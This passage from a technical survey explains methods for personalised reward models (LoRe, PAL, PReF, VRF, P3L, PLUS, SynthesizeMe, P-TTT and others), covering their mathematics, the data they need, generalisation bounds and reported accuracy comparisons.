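*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a linear model, but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The experiments use an existing reward model, kept frozen, and take the 4,096 numbers it computes for each answer just before its final score. A single matrix turns these numbers into the shared features, called basis rewards. Training fits only this matrix and the users' weights. The loss is averaged within each user first, so that people with many choices don't dominate.

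Requiring non-negative weights limits which user preferences the model can represent. With a single feature f, user u's reward difference between responses A and B is w_u × (f(A) − f(B)). If every w_u is non-negative, this difference is either zero or has the same sign for all users, so no two users can rank A and B in opposite orders. For example, a brevity feature could represent a user who loves short answers and another who is indifferent to length, but not one who prefers long answers. If the weights must also sum to one, the single weight is always 1, and all users share the same reward.

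A second feature solves the problem if it is the negative of the first. With weights w on f and 1 − w on −f, the reward is (2w − 1)f. A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) has a reward of 0.8f, and one with weights (0.1, 0.9) has a reward of −0.8f.

The same method works in general with one extra feature. In the worked example, the two users' unrestricted weights, (1.0, −0.5) and (−0.2, 1.0), are points on a plane, and a triangle can be drawn around them. Each corner of the triangle is a set of weights on brevity and formality, so it defines a reward. Any point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Three restricted basis rewards can therefore replace two unrestricted features for every user inside the triangle, and in the same way d + 1 can replace d.

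However, LoRe can't represent a newcomer whose tastes fall outside the triangle. If every basis reward ranks A above B, for example, then so does every average of them, even if the user prefers B. Barreto and colleagues say that the restriction makes LoRe slightly less expressive than RFM. How much this matters depends on how widely the training users' tastes are spread. The restriction also helps when data are scarce, because it stops the weights from growing without limit when they explain all of a newcomer's few choices perfectly.

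A preprocessing error affected LoRe's published accuracies, so the comparison at the end of this section uses another group's results for LoRe. A later section discusses the error.

### Ideal points

In a linear model, more of a feature is always better or always worse for a given user, which doesn't fit someone who likes moderately formal answers. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each user has a favourite point in a space of answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. If formality runs from 0 to 1 and a user's ideal is 0.5, an answer at 0.5 is best and answers at 0.1 and 0.9 are equally poor.

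PAL learns a network f that places prompts and answers in a space where distance reflects people's judgements. It also learns K prototypes, and each user's point is a weighted average of them:

a_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K

The weights are again non-negative and sum to one, so a user whose ideal lies outside the region between the prototypes is out of reach. The network maps a_u into the same space, to a point z_u = f(a_u), and the reward is the negative squared distance from it:

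r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − z_u‖²

(Chen and colleagues call the distance itself the reward, so in their formulas a smaller value is better. In a variant of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt.)

PAL is closer to the linear model than it looks. Expanding the squares gives

r_u(x, A) − r_u(x, B) = 2 z_u · (f(x, A) − f(x, B)) − (‖f(x, A)‖² − ‖f(x, B)‖²)

The first term is a linear model with weights 2z_u, and the second is the same for every user. In the formality example, the reward equals formality minus formality squared, plus a constant. A linear model could also represent this user if it had learned squared formality as an extra feature. PAL therefore adds a particular structure, which a flexible φ can learn if the data support it.

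Fitting a new user is harder in PAL. The reward depends on z_u in a simple way, but the network f computes z_u from the user's weights, so fitting those weights is no longer a logistic regression with a single best solution. For a new user who has made no choices, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the known users' weights.

### Why a feature need not have a meaning

If people defined the features in advance, it can be reasonable to read a user's weights, such as 1.0 for brevity and −0.5 for formality, as a description of that person. This reading isn't justified for learned features, because users' choices don't determine what the individual features are.

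Take any invertible d × d matrix M, and replace the features by φ′ = Mφ and every user's weights by w′_u = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w_u. Then

w′_u · φ′ = w_uᵀ M⁻¹ M φ = w_u · φ

Every reward stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. No amount of preference data can favour one version over the other.

In the worked example, M could replace brevity and formality with their sum and their difference. Answer A then scores (1.0, 0.6) and B scores (1.2, −0.6). The user's weights change from (1.0, −0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and the reward difference is still 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.85. But "brevity plus formality" is not a quality anyone would name, and the user's weight on it is positive even though they dislike formality.

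The similarity between users' weights also depends on how the features are defined. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and one user has weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1), so their vectors are at right angles. If formality is replaced by the sum of brevity and formality, the same two users have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1), at an angle of 135 degrees. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if the users look unrelated in a plot of one model's weights and nearly opposed in a plot of the other's.

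Training choices rule out some possibilities but not all. The penalty in PReF discourages very long user vectors, which helps set the scale of the features. But rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their lengths, so the penalty is the same for every rotated version. LoRe's restriction rules out any mixture that would give a user a negative weight, but it still permits other mixtures if the users' weights leave room inside the triangle.

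Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found interpretable features in their simulated data. They took the principal components, the directions along which the scores vary most, and asked GPT-4 to label each one from the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits they had built into the simulated users. Ordering the directions by how much the scores vary along them selects one of the equivalent sets of features. This works well if the qualities people care about vary independently and by different amounts, conditions that a simulation can meet more easily than a real population.

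A model's predictions about a user do not depend on M, so they are a safer basis for describing that user than the weights are. To check whether the model predicts that a user prefers short answers, a developer can compare its rewards for a short and a long version of the same answer.

### Estimating the weights from very few choices

A new user may provide fewer choices than there are features, in which case many different sets of weights will fit those choices equally well. The method then needs another basis for selecting among them.

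PReF fits a new user's weights with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. A user with all weights at zero has a reward of zero for every answer, so the penalty in effect treats people as indifferent until they show otherwise. For example, if the two answers in each of a new user's first few pairs are equally accurate, the user's weight on an accuracy feature stays at zero, even if everyone else in the data prefers accurate answers. Pulling the weights towards the population average instead would avoid this.

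In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a meta-learning method they call Meta Reward Modeling to learn a good starting point for the weights from the training users. The general procedure is to fit weights for a training user from the current starting point with only a few of that user's choices, check the result on their other choices, and then adjust the starting point so that the next short fit does better. Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so a long enough fit would usually end in the same place wherever it began. The starting point matters because a newcomer's fit uses few choices and few steps, and so ends close to where it started.

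Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine shared features with an encoder like VPL's. Their method, VRF, describes each user with a bell curve, as VPL does, and turns this curve into weights:

1. An encoder converts each of the user's past pairs into a bell curve of its own.
2. VRF multiplies these curves together, which gives more influence to pairs with a small variance. If one pair has mean 1 and variance 0.25 and another has mean 0 and variance 1, the result has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2.
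3. Each shared feature also has a bell curve, learned in training. VRF measures the distance between the user's curve and each feature's curve, taking both the means and the spreads into account.
4. A softmax function turns the distances into weights that are non-negative and sum to one, with the largest weight on the closest feature.

VRF therefore computes a new user's weights in a single pass through the encoder, using a map of preferences learned from all users. The pass takes 0.6 milliseconds per user after the language model has processed the user's history. PAL, LoRe and PReF take between 83 and 114 milliseconds to fit their weights.

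The variance in step 2 is a limited measure of uncertainty because it shrinks with every additional pair, whether or not the pairs agree. Lee and colleagues show an example in which a user with diverse preferences has a larger variance than a more consistent user with the same number of pairs. But that difference can only come from the variances the encoder gave the individual pairs, because the formula doesn't compare their means.

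VRF also moves its predicted probability closer to 50% when a user's features give conflicting scores for a pair of answers. Suppose a user has equal weights on two features, and answer A's score minus answer B's is 4 on one and −2 on the other. The average difference is 1, which would normally give A a 73% chance of being preferred. The variance is 9, so VRF divides the average difference by √(1 + 9π/8), or about 2.1, which lowers the probability to about 62%. This adjustment never changes which answer is predicted to win, so it affects accuracy only through training, where such pairs have less influence.

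Lee and colleagues compared VRF with the earlier methods, using the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for each. The table shows their results on simulated users from PersonalLLM in the most diverse setting, where nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models.

| Method | Known simulated users | New simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
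| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

All four earlier methods did worse than a shared reward on new users. This is surprising for LoRe because the simulated users' true weights are non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe assumes. PReF did very well on known users but worst of all on new users, although it had been the best method on new users in its own paper's simulation. This may be because its initial decomposition works best when many users judge each pair, as they did in that simulation.

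With real annotators, the differences are much smaller. Lee and colleagues used PRISM and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. On both, VRF predicted about 62% of new users' choices correctly, against about 60% for a shared reward, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points across five runs. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues' method scored 59.7% in these runs, slightly below the shared reward's 60.2%.

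On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points compared with 8.4 for the shared reward. This improvement need not come from modelling individual users better, because moving all of an overconfident model's probabilities closer to 50% also narrows the gap. On the larger of the two TL;DR training sets, the gap was slightly wider with VRF (12.2 points) than with the shared reward (11.6).

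## How many people and how many comparisons are needed?

A personalised reward model learns its shared features from many people's choices, and a new user's weights from the few choices that user has made. For training, developers have to decide whether to ask many people for a few comparisons each or a few people for many. They also have to decide how many comparisons to ask each new user for, and which ones.

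### A bound for the training data

Barreto and colleagues studied the training data with a generalisation bound, which limits how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

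The true loss is the average over new comparisons by random members of the population, most of whom were never raters. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1. The remaining terms are as follows:

- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For a risk of 5%, g is about 3.7.
- W is the within-rater variance, which measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters.
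- B is the between-rater variance, which measures how much the average loss differs from one rater to another. It is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly.

Increasing the number of comparisons per rater, n, reduces only W/n. If the number of raters, m, is fixed, the bound therefore doesn't approach zero as n grows, because more choices by the same people provide no information about everyone else. The bound approaches zero as m grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even with one comparison per rater. For a fixed total of mn comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one.

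For example, with δ = 0.05 and invented variances W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, 1,000 raters making one comparison each give W/n + B = 0.05. The square root term in the bound is then about 57.7, so the bound is (3.7 + 57.7) / 3,000, or about 0.020.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.274 |
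| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The bound for a hundred raters who each answer an unlimited number of questions is still twice as high as the bound for a thousand raters who each answer one.

The bound exaggerates the difference, though. Its proof treats each rater's average loss as a single observation, so the bound is larger with fewer raters, even if they are all alike. With B = 0, it shouldn't matter how many people make the 1,000 comparisons, but the bound is still 0.018 for 1,000 raters and 0.033 for 100. The standard error of the training loss is a better guide. In the original example it is about 0.007 for 1,000 raters and 0.012 for 100, so asking more people still helps, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.3.

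### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Training picks whichever model fits the data best, rather than one fixed in advance, so the chosen model's training loss is usually lower than its loss on new data. Barreto and colleagues cover this case with a second bound, in which g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could have picked. Because of the logarithm, a thousandfold increase in N adds only about 7 to g. But if the model stores a separate vector for each user, ln N grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. Recruiting more raters for one comparison each then adds parameters as fast as it adds data.

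To avoid this, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of a user's weights as part of the model. The model takes some of a person's choices, fits that person's weights to them and predicts another choice, so only the shared features are left to learn. The second bound then applies, but each rater has to supply the choices for fitting as well as the n choices that the bound counts. So n = 1 can mean ten or more choices per person. (Repeated choices are also needed to tell an inconsistent rater from an unusual one, which a later section discusses.)

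The experiments don't show how best to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. When Barreto and colleagues raised the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100, accuracy on new users improved. But they also trained proportionally longer to keep the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total number of comparisons rose fivefold.

Both bounds also assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. In a simulation where raters and users came from different populations, accuracy fell for both RFM and the shared reward, but much more for the shared reward.

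### Why it helps if users differ

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies how the variety of users affects learning. It assumes a fixed, finite group of users whose rewards follow the linear model. In each round, a random user submits a query, the system samples two or more answers, and the user picks one. The system then refits the shared features and every user's weights to all the choices so far, and becomes more likely to produce answers with a high estimated reward.

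Kang measures mistakes by regret, which is the difference in each round between the user's true reward for their best answer and for the answer the system ranks first. If the users are diverse enough, the total expected regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs; otherwise, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithmic bound applies only to learners whose answers stay reasonably close to those of the starting model.

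Users are "diverse enough" if their choices can expose any rival model that has almost the same user weights as the true model but different features, and that ranks the wrong answer first for somebody. Each such rival must therefore give noticeably different rewards from the true model for at least some users. It is sufficient, though not required, that the users' weights vary in every direction of the feature space, which takes at least as many users as features. Varied users test different combinations of the same features, so features that are wrong for one user are hard to reconcile with everyone else's choices.

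The claim that diversity is necessary looks doubtful. Kang also assumes a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best answers, and a closed and bounded set of possible models. Together, these assumptions appear to guarantee the diversity condition. If users' choices can't distinguish a rival model from the true one, the rival must give every user almost the same rewards. When those rewards all differ by less than half the gap, both models give each user the same best answer, so the rival makes no mistakes. Kang's own theorem for a fixed dataset relies on these assumptions alone, without a separate diversity condition.

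Kang's online simulation used ten users, ten features and a diverse set of weights. Regret occurred mostly in the early rounds, as predicted, but the simulation doesn't test whether diversity is necessary either, because it had no comparison group that lacked diversity.

Variety among the training users has a clearer benefit for people outside that group. Suppose the true features are brevity and formality, and every training user weights them equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two. A model could learn two identical features, each equal to half the sum, and predict all these users perfectly. But no weights on those features could represent a newcomer who likes brevity and dislikes formality. One training user with that taste would have exposed the error. Kang compares the diversity condition to a similar requirement in transfer learning, that the training tasks cover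 the features a later task will need.

### How many choices a new user needs

Barreto and colleagues measured how many choices are needed to place one new user, which neither the bounds nor Kang's theorem gives. Their simulated users like or dislike each of 13 properties. The shared reward scored 62.6% on the same task.

| Choices from the new user | RFM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
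| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

After five choices, a newcomer would still have been better off with the shared reward. Most of the improvement came by the thirtieth choice, and the next 60 added only about two points. These users were perfectly consistent, which real people are not. (On real data, few-shot adaptation did not help, as a later section explains.)

A model can learn little about a user from a handful of choices. If each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 things, there are 8,192 possible users. A choice between two answers can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so if all users are equally likely, it takes at least 13 choices to identify one. Random questions take longer because the model could have guessed many of the answers.

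### Choosing the most informative questions

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, chooses each question in the light of the user's previous answers. It keeps a matrix H that records how thoroughly the questions so far have tested each combination of features:

H = Σ p(1 − p) · ddᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions already asked. For each one, d is the difference between the two answers' feature scores, and p is the model's probability, with its current weights, that the user prefers the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a question adds little to the sum if the user's choice is predictable. The last term comes from the penalty on large weights. The model's uncertainty about a new pair with difference d is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and PReF looks for the pair that maximises this value.

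Suppose the features are again brevity and formality, and β = 1. A newcomer has answered four questions in which the two answers differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in formality, and chose the shorter answer two of the four times. The estimated weights are then zero and p is 0.5 for each question, so the diagonal entries of H are 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 for brevity and 1 for formality. The uncertainty is 1/√2 (about 0.71) for another pair that differs only in brevity, by 1, and 1 for a pair that differs only in formality, by the same amount. The next question should therefore be about formality.

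PReF can create such a pair instead of finding one in a dataset. It calculates the combination of features that it has tested least and has a language model generate two answers at opposite ends of it. But these questions can only test features that the reward model has already learned, so they won't reveal anything else the user cares about.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. In their experiments with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Their study with volunteers is weaker evidence for the number because everyone answered exactly 15 questions before the evaluation.

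In Poddar and colleagues' method, VPL, a whole set of questions is chosen before the user answers any of them. VPL looks for the set with the highest mutual information, meaning the set whose answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's vector z the most. A pair on which users disagree should therefore be more useful than one on which they all agree. VPL samples candidate sets from the preference data, runs the encoder on the possible answers to each set, and keeps the set that scores highest. To simplify the calculation, Poddar and colleagues assume that all patterns of answers are equally likely. This may overrate questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, because an answer that almost nobody would give counts as much as the common one.

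In simulated control tasks, this selection achieved the same performance with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the approach could transfer to language models, but they didn't test it there. Choosing the set in advance lets every newcomer answer the same short survey. PReF can adapt its later questions to the person, but it has to generate new answers for them to compare as it goes.

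### Learning from anonymous comparisons

Most of these methods need to know which training comparisons came from the same person. That information can be missing because a dataset has been anonymised, or because each rater made only one comparison, in which case an ID reveals nothing. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* introduces a method for such data called P3L. It works on trajectories, which are recordings of what a robot or simulated car did, and has four steps:

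1. An encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It learns without preference labels, by placing two partly masked copies of one trajectory closer together than copies of different trajectories.
2. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may like what another dislikes.
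4. For a new user, P3L calculates the average log-probability that each direction gives to the user's choices. A softmax turns these averages into weights, and the weighted sum of the directions defines the user's reward.

Step 4 works with any number of choices. More choices make the weights more reliable but don't concentrate them further on one direction, because P3L averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them. For example, if there are only two opposite directions, and one gives each of a user's choices a probability of 90% while the other gives it 10%, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 after five choices and after 500. VPL's version for control tasks only works with a fixed number of choices, so the P3L experiments needed a separate VPL model for each number. VPL's language version, which has an attention layer, can take two to eight.

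The crowd's labels have a limited effect on the directions. Reversing a choice changes the sign of the difference in step 2, but variance depends on squares, so the sign largely doesn't matter. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which reflects what most people agree on, and principal component analysis subtracts that average. If the crowd is evenly divided, the directions describe how the trajectories differ, regardless of what anyone preferred. Information about preferences then comes only from the new user's own choices.

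The tests used simulated users who each cared about a single objective. In the version with IDs, the encoder also learns to place trajectories chosen by the same person close together.

| Task | One shared reward | VPL | P3L without IDs | P3L with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, three objectives | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Robot arm, four targets | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot, five objectives | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
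| Kitchen robot, four tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

P3L also adapted to users whose objective was missing from the training data. After 30 choices from such a user, the version without IDs scored 78.0% on driving and 94.3% on the robot arm. But on the four kitchen tasks, a robot trained on its rewards did what the user wanted about 5% of the time, compared with 66% for the version with IDs. P3L hasn't been tested on language, and developers have to set the number of directions in advance, which is harder if they don't know how many kinds of preference users have.

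## Is a vector better than a text profile, raw examples or adapted weights?

The methods described so far turn a user's choices into a vector. Developers can also store what they know about a user as a text profile, a short description in ordinary language. They can put raw examples of the user's past choices into the model's input, or use those choices to change some of the model's parameters, so that each user has a set of adapted weights.

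Critics of vectors usually object that a fixed-length vector may lose detail, and that language models, which learn mostly from text, may make poor use of unfamiliar numbers. Text profiles are difficult to learn for a different reason. Nobody can say what a user's correct profile is, so a summariser has no correct examples to learn from.

### Training a summariser together with the reward model

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, avoid the need for a correct profile by judging a summary by its usefulness. Their method, PLUS, trains two language models in alternation:

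1. The summariser receives a few of the user's past choices and writes a summary of under 50 words (under 100 for PRISM). Except in a toy test about pets, its prompt tells it not to focus on the topics of the conversations.
2. The reward model receives the summary with a new prompt and scores the two answers.
3. The summariser's reward is log σ(r(chosen, summary) − r(rejected, summary)), the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's real choice. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries with high rewards more likely.
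4. The reward model trains on the same choices and summaries with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also rewarded summaries for their predictive value, but it used a frozen language model to predict the user's next activity. PLUS was much more accurate when both the summariser and the reward model were trained. On UF-P-2, it scored 69.9% with both trained, compared with 59.7% when a trained reward model used summaries from an untrained summariser and 59.3% when it used summaries from the much larger GPT-4o.

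The pets test, in which half of the simulated users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs, suggests why. The untrained summariser sometimes described a user as someone who likes short, factual statements, which may fit the examples but doesn't show which animal the user prefers. After training, it named the animal. PLUS also scored 93.7% on users who chose between birds and rabbits, which were absent from training, while raw examples scored 72.5% and VPL, Poddar and colleagues' encoder, scored 44.8%.

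With a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, PLUS scored 69.4% on UF-P-2, compared with 58.1% for a shared reward, 58.4% for VPL and 59.6% for raw examples. An "oracle" reward model that received a correct description of the user's type scored 69.1%, so PLUS's summaries contained nearly all the useful information about these users. On UF-P-4, PLUS scored 62.1% and the oracle 70.6%, so the summaries there missed useful information.

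PLUS can also work without rejected answers. When the summariser was given only the answers users had chosen, accuracy was 68.3% on UF-P-2 and 62.5% on UF-P-4. This is an advantage over VPL, which needs pairs of answers, because a chatbot normally shows one answer at a time.

Nam and colleagues also trained PLUS on 1,000 real participants from PRISM. They tested it on other conversations by the same people and on 308 people who were not in the training data.

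| Reward model | Known real users | New real users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Raw examples | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Given the user's own survey ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

On PRISM, PLUS was about three points better than the shared reward for known users and three points worse for new ones. Either difference could be noise, because the test set has only about 1,000 pairs and each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly three points. But the large advantage PLUS had on UF-P-2 clearly did not carry over to new users.

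The summaries appeared more useful when Nam and colleagues gave them to a judge model. GPT-4o predicted 65.9% of new users' choices without a summary and 72.1% with one, but the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% either way. Some of GPT-4o's gain may come from general advice about good answers, since the published summaries often describe someone who likes detailed, balanced and factual replies, which would fit many people. The experiment did not include other users' summaries as a comparison.

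Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4o write answers with and without the summaries, and the answers written with them won 72% of comparisons. The reward model in the last row of the table picked the winners. It correctly predicts only 62.3% of new users' choices, so the win rate is weak evidence that the users themselves would have preferred the personalised answers.

### Testing a persona against the user's own choices

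SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, writes profiles without training any model. It splits a user's past choices into a working set and a validation set, then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model sees a prompt and two answers from the working set, guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanation if the guess was wrong.
2. It repeats this on ten random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps to predict the validation choices.
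3. The language model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
4. With the persona in its input, the model goes through the past choices again. The method tries ten selections of worked examples and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy.

The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. The validation steps should remove explanations that sound plausible but don't predict anything, but most users have only 5 to 15 pairs. If three of those are used for validation, a set of explanations with no predictive value still has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such sets, all independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 74%.

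Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real users from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The table shows the results with Llama-3.3-70B, their largest model.

| Model and input | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge model with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge model with selected examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge model with both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
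| Shared reward model, trained on these datasets | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same kind of reward model, trained with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

With this model, the selected examples produced the whole gain, and the persona alone did not help. Personas helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama more. Using persona-writing instructions optimised with the larger model raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised it to 61.6%. The judge models' margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about four points.

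The shared reward model, trained on thousands of other people's choices on the same two platforms, did better than every personalised judge. Information about what users there generally like helped more than a profile of the individual. Adding personas to the shared model changed its accuracy by less than one point on either dataset, well within the margin of error.

### Profiles that also produce embeddings

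A system can use both text and vectors, because an embedding model can convert a text profile into a vector. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) train profiles to work in both forms. Their method, BLUE, recommends products and places and does not score chatbot answers.

A small language model writes several candidate profiles from a user's purchase or review history, and each profile receives two rewards. For the first, a frozen embedding model turns the profile into a vector twice, once alone and once with the user's ten most recent items. The reward is high if these vectors are close to the vector of the item the user chose next and far from those of other items. The second reward is one point if the language model, using only the profile, picks the correct next item from a list. Training favours profiles that score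 above the average for that user's candidates.

In the main test, the system ranked the user's real next item among 99 random ones. Random ranking would put it in the top ten 10% of the time. On Amazon clothing purchases, the real item ranked in the top ten 17.5% of the time with an embedding of the full history, 26.6% with BLUE's profile, and 30.6% with the profile and the ten recent items. Without the embedding reward, the last figure fell to 25.2%.

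The profiles lose information, though. When a larger language model predicted the next item from text alone, the full history gave better predictions than BLUE's profile on four of the five datasets, and it gave better predictions of the user's ratings on all five. Combining the profile with ten recent items gave the best next-item predictions on every dataset, which suggests that a summary works better alongside some raw examples than in place of them.

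These results may not transfer to reward models. Most of the 99 random items will be kinds the user never buys, so knowing the user's interests helps a lot. A reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, so those interests do little to distinguish them.

### Whether models use the labels in raw examples

Raw examples keep everything, including the label showing which answer the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models use that label in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They trained small reward models with four of a simulated user's past pairs in the input, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of these pairs without changing the text of the answers.

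They reversed some or all of the four labels, and kept an altered history only if every simulated user who could have produced it would prefer the other answer in the test pair. A model that inferred the user's preference from the labels should therefore have changed its prediction. Averaged over three datasets and two language models, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed.

The models did use the examples. On UF-P-2, accuracy on the training data was 48% without examples and 97% with them, but on new prompts it was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising questions the user had asked before. Their set-up allows another shortcut. Each history consists of four pairs from a pool of 100, which gives about 3.9 million combinations, so a model could memorise which answer went with which combination without learning anything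 about preferences.

A detailed instruction telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2, but on UF-P-4 it lowered the share from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy fell by nearly two points.

Larger models may do better with raw examples. The 70-billion-parameter judge in Ryan and colleagues' experiments benefited from examples, although these had been selected and each came with an explanation. Size alone seems to help only a little, since Nam and colleagues got 61% to 62% on UF-P-2 from raw examples with reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 59.6% at 0.5 billion.

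### Writing the choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues' own method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), uses each label to decide in which direction to change some of the model's parameters. These parameters, called fast weights, adapt to each user while the rest of the model stays fixed.

In each layer of the language model, one block computes a list of numbers k and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output, Wk. P-TTT adapts this matrix in every sixth layer. It runs the chosen and the rejected answer of a past pair through the model separately and records k at the last token of each, where it can reflect the prompt and the whole answer. These lists are k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. The update is

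W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, 0.5 in the experiments. The vector v is a learned projection of the final layer, which computes the reward. It represents a direction associated with higher rewards. Multiplying the column v by the row (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ gives a matrix of the same shape as W.

The formula is one step of gradient descent on the loss

v · Wk⁻ − v · Wk⁺

This loss is low when the output for the chosen answer has a larger component along v than that for the rejected answer. Its gradient has a simple closed form, so P-TTT can update the weights without the slow backpropagation that ordinary training requires.

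After the update, a new answer with activation k produces the output

Wk + ηv[(k⁺ − k⁻) · k]

where W is the original matrix. The bracket is a single number, which is positive if the new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. Suppose k had only two entries, for brevity and formality, and the user chose an answer with (0.8, 0.2) over one with (0.3, 0.9). The difference is (0.5, −0.7). A new answer with (0.9, 0.3) gets 0.45 − 0.21 = 0.24, and one with (0.2, 0.8) gets 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.46. The short, informal answer therefore moves towards a higher reward and the long, formal one towards a lower reward. With several past pairs, the model adds up their contributions.

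P-TTT is closer to a user vector than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues' proofs consider a single adapted layer, and in the second proof v is simply the weight vector of the final reward layer. In that case, the personal part of the reward is proportional to

[Σ(k⁺ − k⁻)] · k

This is a linear model with shared features k and a user vector equal to the sum of the differences. Up to scale, this vector is also the first gradient step that logistic regression would take from zero weights. The full model is more complicated because changes in one layer pass through later ones, but the user-specific part of each adapted matrix still depends on just one vector.

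The update changes the weights by the full amount for every pair, even if the model would already have predicted the user's choice. If a user supplied 40 similar pairs instead of 4, the formula would make the personal part of the reward about ten times as large. The experiments always used four pairs, so they don't show whether this causes problems.

In the label-reversal test, 77.81% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions changed, compared with 14.05% for raw examples. Part of this result follows from the formula, because reversing a label changes the sign of k⁺ − k⁻. In the single-layer case, reversing every label exactly reverses the personal part of the reward. The prediction can still stay the same if the shared part is larger. For example, if the shared part favours an answer by 0.5 and the personal part adds 0.3, the reversal reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, and the same answer wins.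 The test shows that P-TTT responds to labels, but accuracy on new pairs is needed to show whether that response is useful.

### Comparing the four forms

Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with earlier methods on simulated users. The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. It includes SPL, which is Kim and Kim's extension of VPL, and Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a starting point for each user's weights.

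| Method | Form | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | None | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | Vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | Vector | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| PLUS | Text profile | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Examples in the input | Raw examples | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights on shared features | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | Adapted weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

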